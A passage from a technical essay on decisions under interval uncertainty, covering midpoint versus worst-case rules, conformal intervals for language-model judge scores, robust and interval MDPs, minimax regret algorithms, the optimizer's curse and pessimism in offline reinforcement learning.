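| Concrete | 5.75 | 7.34 | 5.86 | 5.43 |
| Housing | 5.17 | 6.88 | 5.07 | 5.05 |
| Power plant | 3.40 | 3.47 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Midpoint regression did worse than the projection loss on all five datasets, and its error on housing was 36% higher than that of the best method. The midpoints are correct on average in this setup, but the midpoint of a wide interval can be off by up to half the interval's width, and midpoint regression gives it as much weight as the midpoint of a narrow one. The last column also complicates the case for a worst-case objective, because averaging over plausible labels did at least as well as taking the worst of them on every dataset, and much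 better on airfoil. The benefit seems to come from excluding implausible labels rather than from preparing for the worst of those that remain.

The ranking of the methods changed when the researchers placed the true values nearer the centre of the intervals. Midpoint regression did best when the true value always lay in the middle 40% of the interval, or in the middle 60% if they also excluded narrow intervals. It did especially badly when the true value tended to lie near one end. The other methods also did worse when that was always the same end, but improved when it was sometimes the lower end and sometimes the upper, probably because such intervals overlap less and rule out more wrong values.

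To test what happens when labellers exaggerate their uncertainty, the researchers also widened every interval by the same proportion on both sides. This left the midpoints unchanged, and the error of midpoint regression stayed about the same. The other methods got worse, and midpoint regression outperformed them by the time the intervals had doubled in width.

To test the smoothness constraint, Pukdee and colleagues trained two networks with the projection loss on 18 more tabular datasets, limiting how fast the output of one network could change. They report that the constrained network did significantly better on 14 datasets, meaning that the ranges of one standard error around the two averages didn't overlap over five runs. This is a weaker requirement than a conventional significance test. The gains varied a lot. The error fell from 1.46 to 0.54 on a dataset about superconductors, but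 only from 39.08 to 38.97 on one about airline delays. On a dataset about graphics processors, the unconstrained network was clearly better, with an error of 25.1 against 29.8. The constrained network also had one more setting to tune, the limit itself, and the researchers tried six values for it.

### Do midpoints improve the scores of language-model judges?

Developers often use a language model as a judge to rate another model's text, for example from 1 to 5. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns these ratings into intervals with conformal prediction. In its simplest form, this method compares predicted scores with human ratings on a calibration set, finds the margin of error that covers 90% of cases, and puts that margin around each new prediction. About 90% of the new intervals then contain the human rating, if the new cases resemble the calibration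 set.

Sheng and colleagues tested whether the midpoint of such an interval is closer to human ratings than the judge's own score. They compared the two for three judges and four qualities of written summaries, and the midpoint had a lower average error in all 12 comparisons. The largest improvements were for fluency. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the mean absolute error fell from 1.98 to 0.49 and the mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44.

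Most of this gain may come from the human ratings rather than from the midpoint, because the calibration step uses those ratings and the raw scores were not corrected with them. If a judge rates fluency two points too low on average, any method that learns this from human ratings will greatly reduce the error. A fairer comparison would correct the judge's scores with an ordinary regression on the same human ratings, without intervals.

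The rankings improved much less, which supports this reading. Sheng and colleagues also compared the midpoint with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. The midpoint's ranking of the summaries was closer to the human ranking in only 4 of the 12 comparisons, or 6 if the ends of the intervals are rounded to valid ratings. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response depends on the ranking, so adding two points to every score would not change its choice.

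Wide intervals can also give good and bad answers nearly the same midpoint score. For one set of reasoning tasks, a common conformal method produced intervals with an average width of 3.82 on a five-point scale. An interval that wide must have a midpoint between 2.91 and 3.09 to fit on the scale. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reports similarly wide intervals for judges of images and text, with an average width of 3.05 for the method that came closest to 90% coverage. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, combines intervals from several judges but measures only their width and coverage, so it's still unclear whether midpoints of combined intervals are more accurate.

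Sheng and colleagues also showed the judge the interval and asked for a new rating. When the first rating was 4 and the interval was [4.33, 5], the judge typically moved only to 4.33 if fractional ratings were allowed. This is the smallest change that gives a projection loss of zero, and it leaves the rating below the midpoint of 4.67.

### What a policy inherits from its critic

A critic combines the two tasks from the start of this section, because it predicts returns and the policy then maximises its predictions. Suppose the training data contain only an interval for each return. A critic trained to minimise worst-case absolute error learns a value of 2 for an action whose return lies in [−2, 6], so the policy acts. The training objective limits large prediction errors, not large losses from acting, so a "worst-case" critic produces a policy that follows the midpoint rule. With two independent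 options, that policy also minimises the largest regret, as the previous section showed.

To get a maximin policy, the designer has to train the critic on the lower bounds. The critic then learns −2 for the action, and the policy keeps the default. The projection loss doesn't determine the choice, which may depend on the network's random starting weights or on what it has learned about similar actions.

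These critics also respond differently to changes in the intervals. If a cautious labeller widens [1, 5] to [−1, 7], the midpoint critic still learns 3, but the lower-bound critic drops from 1 to −1 and its policy stops acting. Smoothness can instead raise the lower bound. In the earlier example, a neighbouring input narrowed [−2, 6] to [2, 6], so even a policy trained on lower bounds would act.

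When returns are random, the choice between absolute and squared error also matters. Suppose three trials of the same action give the intervals [−1, 1], [−1, 1] and [8, 10], with midpoints 0, 0 and 9. A critic trained with absolute error learns the median midpoint, 0, while one trained with squared error on the midpoints learns their mean, 3. If the default is worth 1, only the second critic's policy chooses this action over the default. Worst-case squared error gives about 2.67, between the two, because it combines absolute and squared penalties.

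A designer who wants something between the midpoint and the lower bound can make overestimates more costly than underestimates. Suppose each unit of overestimate costs a and each unit of underestimate costs b. The worst-case cost of predicting z is then the larger of a(z − L) and b(U − z), which is smallest when the two are equal, at

z = (aL + bU)/(a + b).

This is the Hurwicz score with a weight of b/(a + b) on the best value. In the running example, the critic's estimate is 0 when the loss penalizes overestimates three times as heavily as underestimates, and at any higher ratio the policy keeps the default. Critics that learn quantiles, which are chosen percentiles of the return, also use a lopsided loss, but apply it to observed returns rather than to the ends of an interval.

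## How does uncertainty about rewards or dynamics add up over many decisions?

The critics in the previous section learned from an interval for each return. Often a designer has only an interval for each reward or transition probability, and must work out the resulting interval for the return. Small uncertainties in the rewards or probabilities can make that interval very wide.

### The interval Bellman equations

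In an ordinary MDP, the best achievable value V(s) from a state s satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

V(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A standard way to solve it is value iteration, which starts from any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the guesses converge to the true values.

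Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes*, use a pair of equations when rewards and transition probabilities lie in intervals:

V_L(s) = max_a [r_L(s, a) + γ min_p Σ p(s′) V_L(s′)]

V_U(s) = max_a [r_U(s, a) + γ max_p Σ p(s′) V_U(s′)].

Here r_L and r_U are the bounds on the reward, and p ranges over all transition probabilities that the intervals allow. Each equation still provably shrinks errors by the factor γ, so value iteration works for both.

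Suppose the transition probabilities are exact and every reward interval has width w. The upper equation then collects w more than the lower one at every step, so

V_U − V_L = w + γw + γ²w + … = w/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward between −0.05 and 0.15 per step (width w = 0.2) gives a discounted return between −5 and 15, an interval of width 20.

This growth doesn't by itself change the decision, because [−5, 15] is [−0.05, 0.15] multiplied by 100, and every rule gives the same decision for both when the default is 0. The problem arises when errors would partly cancel over time. The equations don't account for this, since one uses the lower bound at every step and the other uses the upper bound.

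The two equations can also select different policies. In the running example, the default is worth 0 and the action is worth somewhere in [−2, 6]. The lower equation selects the default, with a value of 0, and the upper equation selects the action, with a value of 6. The interval [0, 6] bounds the best achievable value, but it isn't the range for either policy, and it leaves out the possible loss of 2 from acting. To get the range for one policy, a designer has to fix that policy and remove the maximum over actions from both equations.

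### Uncertain transitions and the robust backup

Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean studied MDPs whose parameters are given as intervals, and called them bounded-parameter MDPs. These MDPs are more commonly called interval MDPs, the name used in *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), which describes software for solving them.

We can find the minimum over p by sorting the states by value. Suppose an action leads to a good state worth 10, a middling state worth 4 or a bad state worth 0, with probabilities in [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.3]. We first give each state its lowest probability, which uses 0.7 of the total. We then assign the remaining 0.3 from the worst state upwards. The bad state gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper limit, and the middling state gets 0.1, so the minimum expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.8. Assigning the remainder from the best state downwards gives the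 maximum, 8.4.

The ranking of the states depends on their values, which the algorithm doesn't have at the start. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) therefore ranks them by the current estimates, finds the worst model for that ranking, runs one pass of value iteration, and ranks them again. The estimates converge to bounds on the optimal value of each state. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still uses a version of this approach, with the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.

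In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for more general sets of models. A robust MDP has an uncertainty set 𝒰(s, a) of possible rewards and transition probabilities for each state and action, and the robust Bellman backup is

V(s) = max_a min over (r, p) in 𝒰(s, a) of [r + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′)].

This applies the maximin rule at every step, as if an imaginary adversary picked the worst model after each action.

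### Why rectangular sets are easy to solve and overcautious

The robust backup finds the worst case for one state and action at a time. This is valid if the uncertainty is rectangular, which means that the set of models is a Cartesian product of separate sets, one for each state and action, so the worst choice for one never restricts the choice for another. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that with rectangular sets every pass of the backup shrinks the error, and that non-rectangular sets have no such backup. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that, with no assumption about the set, even approximating a policy's worst-case performance is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast method.

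Rectangular uncertainty sets can make robust planning too pessimistic when one unknown affects several steps. Suppose a courier flies a parcel to an island and returns. The wind blows from the east or from the west all day, and nobody knows which. Each leg takes three hours against the wind and one hour with it, so the round trip always takes four hours. A rectangular set treats the legs separately, so it includes a case where the wind blows against the aircraft both ways, which would take six hours. If the round trip by boat always takes five hours, robust planning with this set selects the boat, although flying is an hour faster in either wind.

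Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) point out in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that worst-case policies are often too cautious, and that independence makes this worse because every parameter can take its worst value at once. In the courier's case, robust planning goes beyond a preference for caution. It rejects an option that is better under every possible model, because it evaluates that option under an impossible one.

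*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a simple check for a weaker property called s-rectangularity. The transitions out of two different states may not share an unknown parameter or be linked by a constraint. The wind example fails an equivalent check for travel times because the wind affects both legs. A limit on total error also fails. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the example of all models within a fixed total distance of an estimated one, where a large error in one state leaves less room for error in the others. Giving each state-action pair its own limit would make the set rectangular, but if there are 100 pairs and each gets the full limit, the adversary can introduce 100 times as much total error.

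Two weaker forms of rectangularity remove some of the excess caution and still allow efficient computation, though neither covers every shared unknown. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses independently in each state, but the uncertainty set may link the actions within a state. Under r-rectangularity, all transitions are mixtures of a few shared factors, and only the factors vary independently.

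### One hundred steps worth 1 plus or minus 2

Suppose a policy takes 100 steps, each with a reward of 1 plus or minus 2, and there is no discounting. Each reward lies in [−1, 3], so the total lies in [−100, 300]. If the default of not acting is worth 0, the maximin choice is not to act, because the policy might lose 100.

Now suppose the errors are independent and uniform between −2 and 2. Each has a variance of 4²/12, or about 1.33. Variances of independent errors add up, so the total has a mean of 100, a variance of about 133 and a standard deviation of about 11.5. The total is very unlikely to fall outside 65 to 135. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, the chance of a loss (a total below zero) is under four in a million. The bound holds for any independent errors that stay within these limits and have a mean of zero.

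The word "independent" has two meanings here. In a rectangular set, it means that any combination of values is possible. In statistics, it means that one error carries no information about another, so 100 extreme errors in a row are extraordinarily unlikely. A set contains no probabilities, so it can't represent how unlikely that run is, and maximin judges a policy by its worst case regardless.

The wide interval is right if all the steps share one error. If the error is uniform between −2 and 2 but the same at every step, the total is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 300. Its standard deviation is about 115, and the chance of a loss is 25%. A reward model can produce errors like this if it overrates a certain kind of answer whenever it appears.

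Most cases lie between these extremes. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

100 × 1.33 × (1 + 99ρ).

A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 11.5 to 38, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 82. With discounting, the worst-case interval is still much wider than the spread of independent errors. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, the interval extends 10 either side of its centre, whereas independent uniform errors give a standard deviation of about 0.41. A designer therefore needs to know how errors are related as well as how large each one can be.

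An advantage of shared errors is that a learner that observes its rewards can discover them at the first step. It can try the action once, stop if the result is bad, and lose at most 1 instead of 100. This requires a policy with memory. Rigter and colleagues note that policies may need to depend on the history when uncertainties are linked, whereas worst-case planning with independent uncertainties needs only policies that look at the current state.

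### Why worst-case planning over reward functions needs a common zero

A set of complete reward functions can represent errors shared across steps, because each candidate function assigns a value to every step. One way to obtain such a set is inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. It treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the goal itself. Suppose a designer writes rewards for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, without considering lava. Those rewards are consistent with the designer either liking or disliking lava, so both kinds of reward function remain possible. If the robot later encounters lava, it can plan for the worst-case candidate and go around.

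This evidence can't determine each candidate's zero point. Adding 10 to the value of every route doesn't change which route is best, so a candidate with the extra 10 explains the designer's choices equally well. But adding a constant under only one candidate can change the maximin choice, as the earlier comparison of maximin with minimax regret showed.

Suppose a robot can take a detour or a shortcut. The first reward function gives 4 for the detour and 6 for the shortcut, and the second gives 4 and 1. Maximin selects the detour, but it switches to the shortcut if we add 10 to both values under the second function.

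The planner can remove the constant by choosing a reference route and subtracting its value under each candidate. The reference then becomes the default, and maximin selects another policy only if it does better under every candidate. Here the two functions favour different routes, so maximin selects whichever route is the reference. The designer's choice of reference therefore also determines what the robot does when the candidates disagree.

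The constant cancels out of regret, so the largest regret is 2 for the detour and 3 for the shortcut, with or without the extra 10. But the scale of each candidate function still matters. If we double the first function's values, the detour's largest regret rises to 4 and the shortcut becomes the minimax-regret choice.

### Minimax regret over a set of reward functions

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) show how to minimise the largest regret when the transition probabilities are known exactly but the reward function is only partly specified. To do this, they had to replace ordinary dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind value iteration.

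Minimizing the largest regret separately at each step can fail when a learner makes several decisions. For example, a learner chooses between A and B twice. Under one reward function, A is better than B by 4 each time. Under another, B is better by 5 each time. For a single choice, the largest regret is 5 for A and 4 for B, so a step-by-step method selects B both times. If the first function is true, the total regret is 8. Choosing A once and B once has a regret of 4 under the first function and 5 under the second, so its largest regret is 5. The step-by-step method misses this plan because it adds the worst case of each choice, 5 and 4, to get 9, even though those two regrets can't occur together when only one reward function is true. Regan and Boutilier say that setting rewards independently at each stage gives the adversary too much power.

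They instead describe a whole policy by its visitation frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted like later rewards. The policy's value is then a simple weighted sum:

r · f = Σ r(s, a) f(s, a).

A set of frequencies belongs to a real policy if none is negative and the visits to each state balance:

Σ_a f(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) f(s′, a′),

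where start(s) is the probability of starting in s and the right-hand sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The frequencies also explain the earlier formula for the width of a value interval. If the reward for each pair has an interval of width w(s, a), the policy's value has an interval of width Σ f(s, a) w(s, a). The frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), so equal widths w give w/(1 − γ).

Let R be the set of reward functions that fit what the designer has specified, and let g be the frequencies of a rival policy. Minimax regret is then the solution of this problem:

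minimise δ, subject to r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every rival g and every r in R.

The objective and constraints are linear in f and δ, so this is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently, but it has infinitely many constraints. Regan and Boutilier handle them by constraint generation. The algorithm solves the problem with constraints for only a few pairs of rivals and reward functions, then searches for the pair that causes the most regret for the resulting policy. If that regret is greater than δ, the algorithm adds that pair's constraint and solves the problem again. Otherwise the policy is optimal.

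In the example with two choices, suppose the algorithm starts with only the first reward function. Its policy selects A twice, with δ = 0. The search then finds that this policy has a regret of 10 under the second function, because a rival policy could choose B twice. With both functions included, the best policy randomises, selecting A an average of 8/9 times across the two choices, and its regret is 40/9, or about 4.4, under either function. The search finds no reward function that gives this policy a higher regret, so the algorithm stops.

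The search is the slow part because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action. Regan and Boutilier found that exact solutions were feasible only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values made the search much faster, with an average error in minimax regret well under 10%, but the algorithm is then no longer guaranteed to converge. Maximin took considerably less computation because it needs only two linear programmes.

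Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, reduce the computation by considering only rival policies that are optimal for some possible reward function. Each such policy is best within one region of the set of reward functions. Their algorithm starts in one region and crosses its borders into neighbouring regions until it has visited them all. They report that it runs orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method, but the number of regions can be very large. They also cite a proof by Xu and Mannor that computing minimax regret for uncertain rewards is NP-hard.

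### Can dynamic programming approximate regret?

Rigter and colleagues tried to recover a step-by-step method for problems where both costs and transitions are uncertain. They proved that, for a single known model, a policy's regret equals the expected sum of the losses from each action, measured against the best possible continuation. They then let an adversary choose a new model at each step, and claimed that this gives the exact minimax regret for rectangular uncertainty sets.

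Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, withdrew that claim. The loss at each step uses the best continuation under the model chosen for that step, but the next step may use a different model with a different best continuation, so the losses may not add up to the regret under any single model. Although rectangular sets make maximin easy to compute, even finding the largest regret of a given policy is NP-hard for them, according to a proof by Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow that Rigter cites.

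The method remains useful as an approximation when uncertainties are linked. The adversary can change the model only every n steps, so a larger n captures more of the links between steps. Rigter and colleagues tested the method on simulated medical treatment, disaster rescue and underwater navigation. Regret fell as n increased, but computing time rose steeply. The correction doesn't affect these results, because all three problems have linked uncertainties.

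### Which uncertainty is worth removing?

A designer can also ask for more information about the rewards. Regan and Boutilier used questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current interval, so either answer halves the interval.

One strategy was to always ask about the widest interval. The other was to multiply each interval's width by how often either the current policy or its strongest rival visits that state and action, then ask about the interval with the largest product. The second strategy makes sense because, by the formula for the width of a value interval, an interval adds nothing to a policy's uncertainty if the policy never visits that state and action.

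The experiments compared both strategies on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards. The frequency-weighted strategy reduced the largest possible regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or less than two per reward. At that point the policy was provably optimal, even though 67.8% of the total interval width remained. By the end of the questioning, the widest-interval strategy had cut the total width to 15.6%, but it reduced regret more slowly because much of the uncertainty it removed had no effect on the decision.

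Policies based on minimax regret also lost much less than maximin policies under the true reward function. Except in the first few rounds, regret with frequency-weighted questions even achieved a higher worst-case value than the maximin procedures, which optimise exactly that value. This happened because its questions were better at narrowing the intervals that mattered most.

The advantage also appeared in a simulated task of dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs. The questions based on maximin covered 68% and led to worse policies.

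These are small simulations in which every answer is correct. One wrong answer from a person could exclude the true reward function, which would invalidate the guarantee of zero regret. The results still show that a policy can be optimal while most reward intervals remain wide, so the total width of the intervals is a poor measure of how much a learner needs to ask.

### Preparing a few policies in advance

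Sometimes the uncertainty disappears just before the policy starts. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rescue team that must train before a disaster but can inspect the blocked routes on arrival. The team can't prepare a plan for every possible layout, so it prepares k plans and uses the best one for the layout it finds. The aim is to choose the k plans that minimize the largest remaining regret.

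In the example with two choices, a single policy has a regret of at least 4.4. Keeping two policies, one that always selects A and one that always selects B, reduces the regret to zero if the true reward function becomes known in time.

Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a single policy that must choose a fixed action in each state. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in which variables must be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each state represents a variable, the two actions set it to true or false, and each candidate model represents one condition. Any one condition is easy to satisfy, but a policy with zero regret must satisfy them all with the same settings.

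Their exact algorithm, KAPS, searches over ways to group the models and over the policies for each group. In the single-policy case, they compared it with several other methods on 13 problems, with a limit of five minutes each. KAPS had the lowest regret on 11 and was within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. The table shows the largest regret on six problems where KAPS proved that its policy was optimal.

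| Problem | Optimal policy for the average model | Best of the policies optimal for one model | Three-step method of Rigter and colleagues | KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
| Cliff walking | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Maintenance, small | 580 | 555 | 555 | 555 |
| Disaster rescue | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Frozen lake, 5 × 5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
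| Taxi | 35.4 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 12.5 |

The first method replaces the candidate models with their average, much as the midpoint rule replaces an interval with its centre. Its largest regret equals the minimum for power management but is almost three times the minimum for the taxi problem. So although the midpoint rule and minimax regret agree for two independent options, averaging does not always minimise the largest regret in these longer problems. An exact regret method achieves the minimum by definition, however, and the average model might do better on average performance. The comparison also puts the three-step method at a disadvantage by excluding policies that depend on time, since Rigter and colleagues had found that limited memory was crucial to that method's performance.

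Adding a second policy gave the largest reduction in regret on every problem. It eliminated regret for power management and frozen lake, and further policies brought smaller gains. These problems had between 5 and 20 candidate models. In a separate test, KAPS also solved maintenance problems with 100 models in about 100 seconds. The benefit depends on identifying the true model before acting. If the rescue team can't tell which routes are blocked until it is on the road, it has to commit to one of its plans, and the second plan no longer guarantees lower regret.

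## Why not always use the midpoint, and does limited data justify pessimism?

For two independent options, the midpoint rule takes little arithmetic and minimises the largest possible regret. It becomes less reliable when a learner compares many options, because the option with the highest midpoint is often the one whose midpoint is furthest above its true value. The midpoint also depends on the choice of bounds and scale.

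### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 100 options are all worth exactly 0, and a learner estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the learner picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of 100 such estimates averages about 2.5. The learner therefore expects about 2.5 from an option worth 0. If a default option is known to be worth 1, the learner will usually give it up and lose 1.

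Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it arises whenever people take noisy estimates at face value and choose the highest. The proof is short. Let V be the estimate of the chosen option, μ its true value, and μ* the true value of the best option. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the best option, which averages μ* if it is unbiased. No option is worth more than μ*. So

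E[V] ≥ μ* ≥ E[μ].

The gap between E[V] and E[μ] is the expected disappointment. It shrinks when the options really differ, because the winner then owes more to its value and less to its error. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced values and errors of standard deviation 1. A mistake in the simulation made most of the published figures too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the article, replaced them:

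| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Reporting an interval with each estimate doesn't remove the problem. In the example with 100 options, a 95% interval extends 1.96 on either side of the estimate, so the winner's interval runs from about 0.5 to 4.5. Even the maximin rule would usually prefer this option to a default worth 0. But the 95% coverage applies to an option picked in advance, not to one picked for its high estimate. For all 100 intervals to contain their true values 95% of the time, each must extend about 3.5 on either side.

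Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which starts from a prior distribution describing how the options' values typically vary. If the values have mean m and variance τ², and the estimation error has variance σ², then for normal distributions

corrected estimate = m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

With m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, an estimate of 2.5 falls to 1.25. If the prior is right, the expected disappointment is zero. The correction also moves the noisiest estimates furthest, so it can change which option ranks first. A learner with many options can estimate the prior from the data. In the example, the 100 estimates vary about as much as they would from error alone, which suggests that τ² is close to 0 and that all the options are worth about the same.

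This correction differs from caution. Suppose all 100 options are worth 0.5 and the default is worth 0. The winner's estimate is then about 3, and subtracting the margin of 3.5 gives −0.5, so a learner that uses lower bounds keeps the default. But if the errors are independent, the average of all 100 estimates has a standard error of only 0.1. A Bayesian learner can infer from this average that the options are worth about 0.5, so it acts.

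### Moving the midpoint without changing the facts

Whoever supplies the bounds can change the midpoint rule's decision without saying anything false, by reporting a wider interval. If an action's value lies in [−2, 6] and the default is worth 0, the midpoint is 2 and the rule selects the action. The value also lies in [−8, 6], but the midpoint of that interval is −1, so the rule selects the default.

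The same thing happens with statistical intervals. The coin that landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses gave a 95% interval of −0.30 to 0.87 for the value of a bet that wins or loses 1. The midpoint is about 0.28, although the estimate from the observed frequency is 0.40. At 99% confidence, the interval widens to −0.47 to 0.93 and its midpoint falls to 0.23. If the bet costs 0.25 to enter, the midpoint rule uses the same ten tosses to accept it at 95% confidence and decline it at 99%.

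As with the cube, changing the scale can reverse a decision. If a profit lies somewhere between 1 and 100, the midpoint of that range is 50.5 on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the midpoint is 10, because 10 is ten times 1 and a tenth of 100. Someone who follows the midpoint rule would therefore choose this uncertain profit over a guaranteed 30 on the linear scale, but take the guaranteed 30 on the logarithmic scale.

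Applied to a person's total wealth, a logarithmic scale makes the running example depend on how much they own. Someone with wealth W who takes the action ends up with between W − 2 and W + 6. The logarithmic midpoint of this interval is

√[(W − 2)(W + 6)],

which is greater than W only if W is greater than 3. With W = 10 the midpoint is about 11.3, so the person acts. With W = 2.5 it is about 2.1, so they keep the default, because the bad outcome would take 80% of what they own. The logarithmic scale suits someone who stakes their wealth repeatedly and cares about its rate of growth. A linear scale suits a large organisation that makes many small independent bets.

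### Learning from a fixed dataset

The optimizer's curse is especially harmful in offline reinforcement learning, where a learner finds a policy from a fixed dataset of past actions and their results. An online learner that overrates an action will try it, see a poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline learner can't try the action to correct its mistake. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the field has classically aimed to produce a finished policy that is deployed directly, with no further learning.

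Training also tends to lead the policy toward the errors. Rigter describes how a policy trained inside a learned model of the environment exploits the parts of the model that the data don't cover, where the model is inaccurate. This is called distributional shift, because the learned policy visits different situations from those in the dataset. The Bellman equation also spreads errors from one step to the next.

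The common remedy is pessimism, which means lowering each estimate by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. The learner then maximises a lower confidence bound:

score = estimate − margin of error.

Pessimism under limited data is the maximin rule applied to confidence intervals. Unlike a fixed interval, a confidence interval shrinks as data accumulate, so the rule becomes less cautious about actions with many records. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts pessimism with the usual online strategy, which adds a bonus for uncertainty so that the learner explores. It also notes a drawback of pessimistic policies, which is that they avoid poorly covered regions even when the true value there is high.

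Subtracting the margin can change the ranking of actions only when their margins differ. If every action has the same margin, subtracting it changes only how the actions compare with a default whose value is known.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this idea to decisions with many steps. Their algorithm is a version of value iteration for tasks with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. It starts at the last step and works backwards. At step h it does the following:

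1. For each state and action, use the data to estimate the next reward plus the value of the state that follows.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ_h(s, a) that reflects the uncertainty of this estimate.
3. Limit the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay.
4. Select the action with the highest result in each state, and use that result as the state's value when calculating step h − 1.

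The penalties must be large enough to cover the estimation errors from the first stage for every state, action and step at once, with high probability. When they are, Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most

2 Σ_h E*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

where E* is the average over the states and actions that the best policy would visit.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof, for a single step, that choosing the action with the highest lower bound loses at most twice the margin of the best action. The chosen action is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound. The best action's lower bound is at most two margins below its true value, because the estimate can be one margin too low and the learner subtracts another.

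This argument doesn't depend on the margins of the other actions. A learner doesn't need good data about bad actions, because subtracting the margins stops a lucky estimate from making a bad action look best. Jin and colleagues point out that the learned policy can also beat the policy that collected the data. The guarantee is still strong if the records mostly show a bad action but also cover the best one well.

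The guarantee is weak when the data hardly cover the best policy. Jin and colleagues show that this part of the loss is unavoidable in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and dataset for which the expected ratio of the loss to the statistical uncertainty along the best policy's path is at least a fixed constant. Their algorithm matches this limit except for a factor that grows with the number of features and steps, so they call pessimism minimax optimal.

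### When do pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules win?

The word "optimal" in that result depends on dividing the loss by how well the data cover the best policy. Xiao and colleagues examined what happens without the division. They studied a single choice among k actions, where the data contain n observations of a given action. The learner picks the action with the highest value of

average observed reward + α/√n.

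A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, a positive α gives an optimistic one, and α = 0 gives a neutral rule that uses the plain average.

For example, suppose one action is worth 1, the other 100 are worth 0, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows roughly how often each rule selects the good action when the adjustment is 3.5 standard errors.

| Rule | Good action seen 100 times, each bad action once | Good action seen once, each bad action 100 times |
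|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 99.8% | 1% |
| Neutral | almost never | 77% |
| Optimistic | almost never | almost always |

In the left column, one of the bad actions almost always gets a lucky result, and only the pessimistic rule discounts it. In the right column, the pessimistic rule discounts the good action for the same reason. Each rule therefore does better under some conditions, but the learner can't tell from the counts alone whether the often-recorded actions are good or bad, so it doesn't know which column it is in.

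Xiao and colleagues prove a general version of this symmetry. For a fixed number of observations of each action, no rule can guarantee an expected regret below a constant divided by √n_min, where n_min is the number of observations of the least-observed action. Every rule in the family, from pessimistic through neutral to optimistic, matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, as long as the adjustment isn't too large. Ordinary minimax regret therefore gives no reason to prefer pessimism. But the constants in the proof are loose. With two actions worth between 0 and 1, the upper bound falls below 1, the largest regret possible, only after about 200 observations of each.

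Pessimism works well when the data contain many observations of at least one good action. Optimism works well when the data contain many observations of every action worse than some good action. The neutral rule needs both conditions, according to the bounds that Xiao and colleagues derive. In their simulations with 100 actions, pessimism did best when the policy that collected the data took the best action, or the tenth best, 30% of the time. Optimism did best when that policy had rarely tried the top actions.

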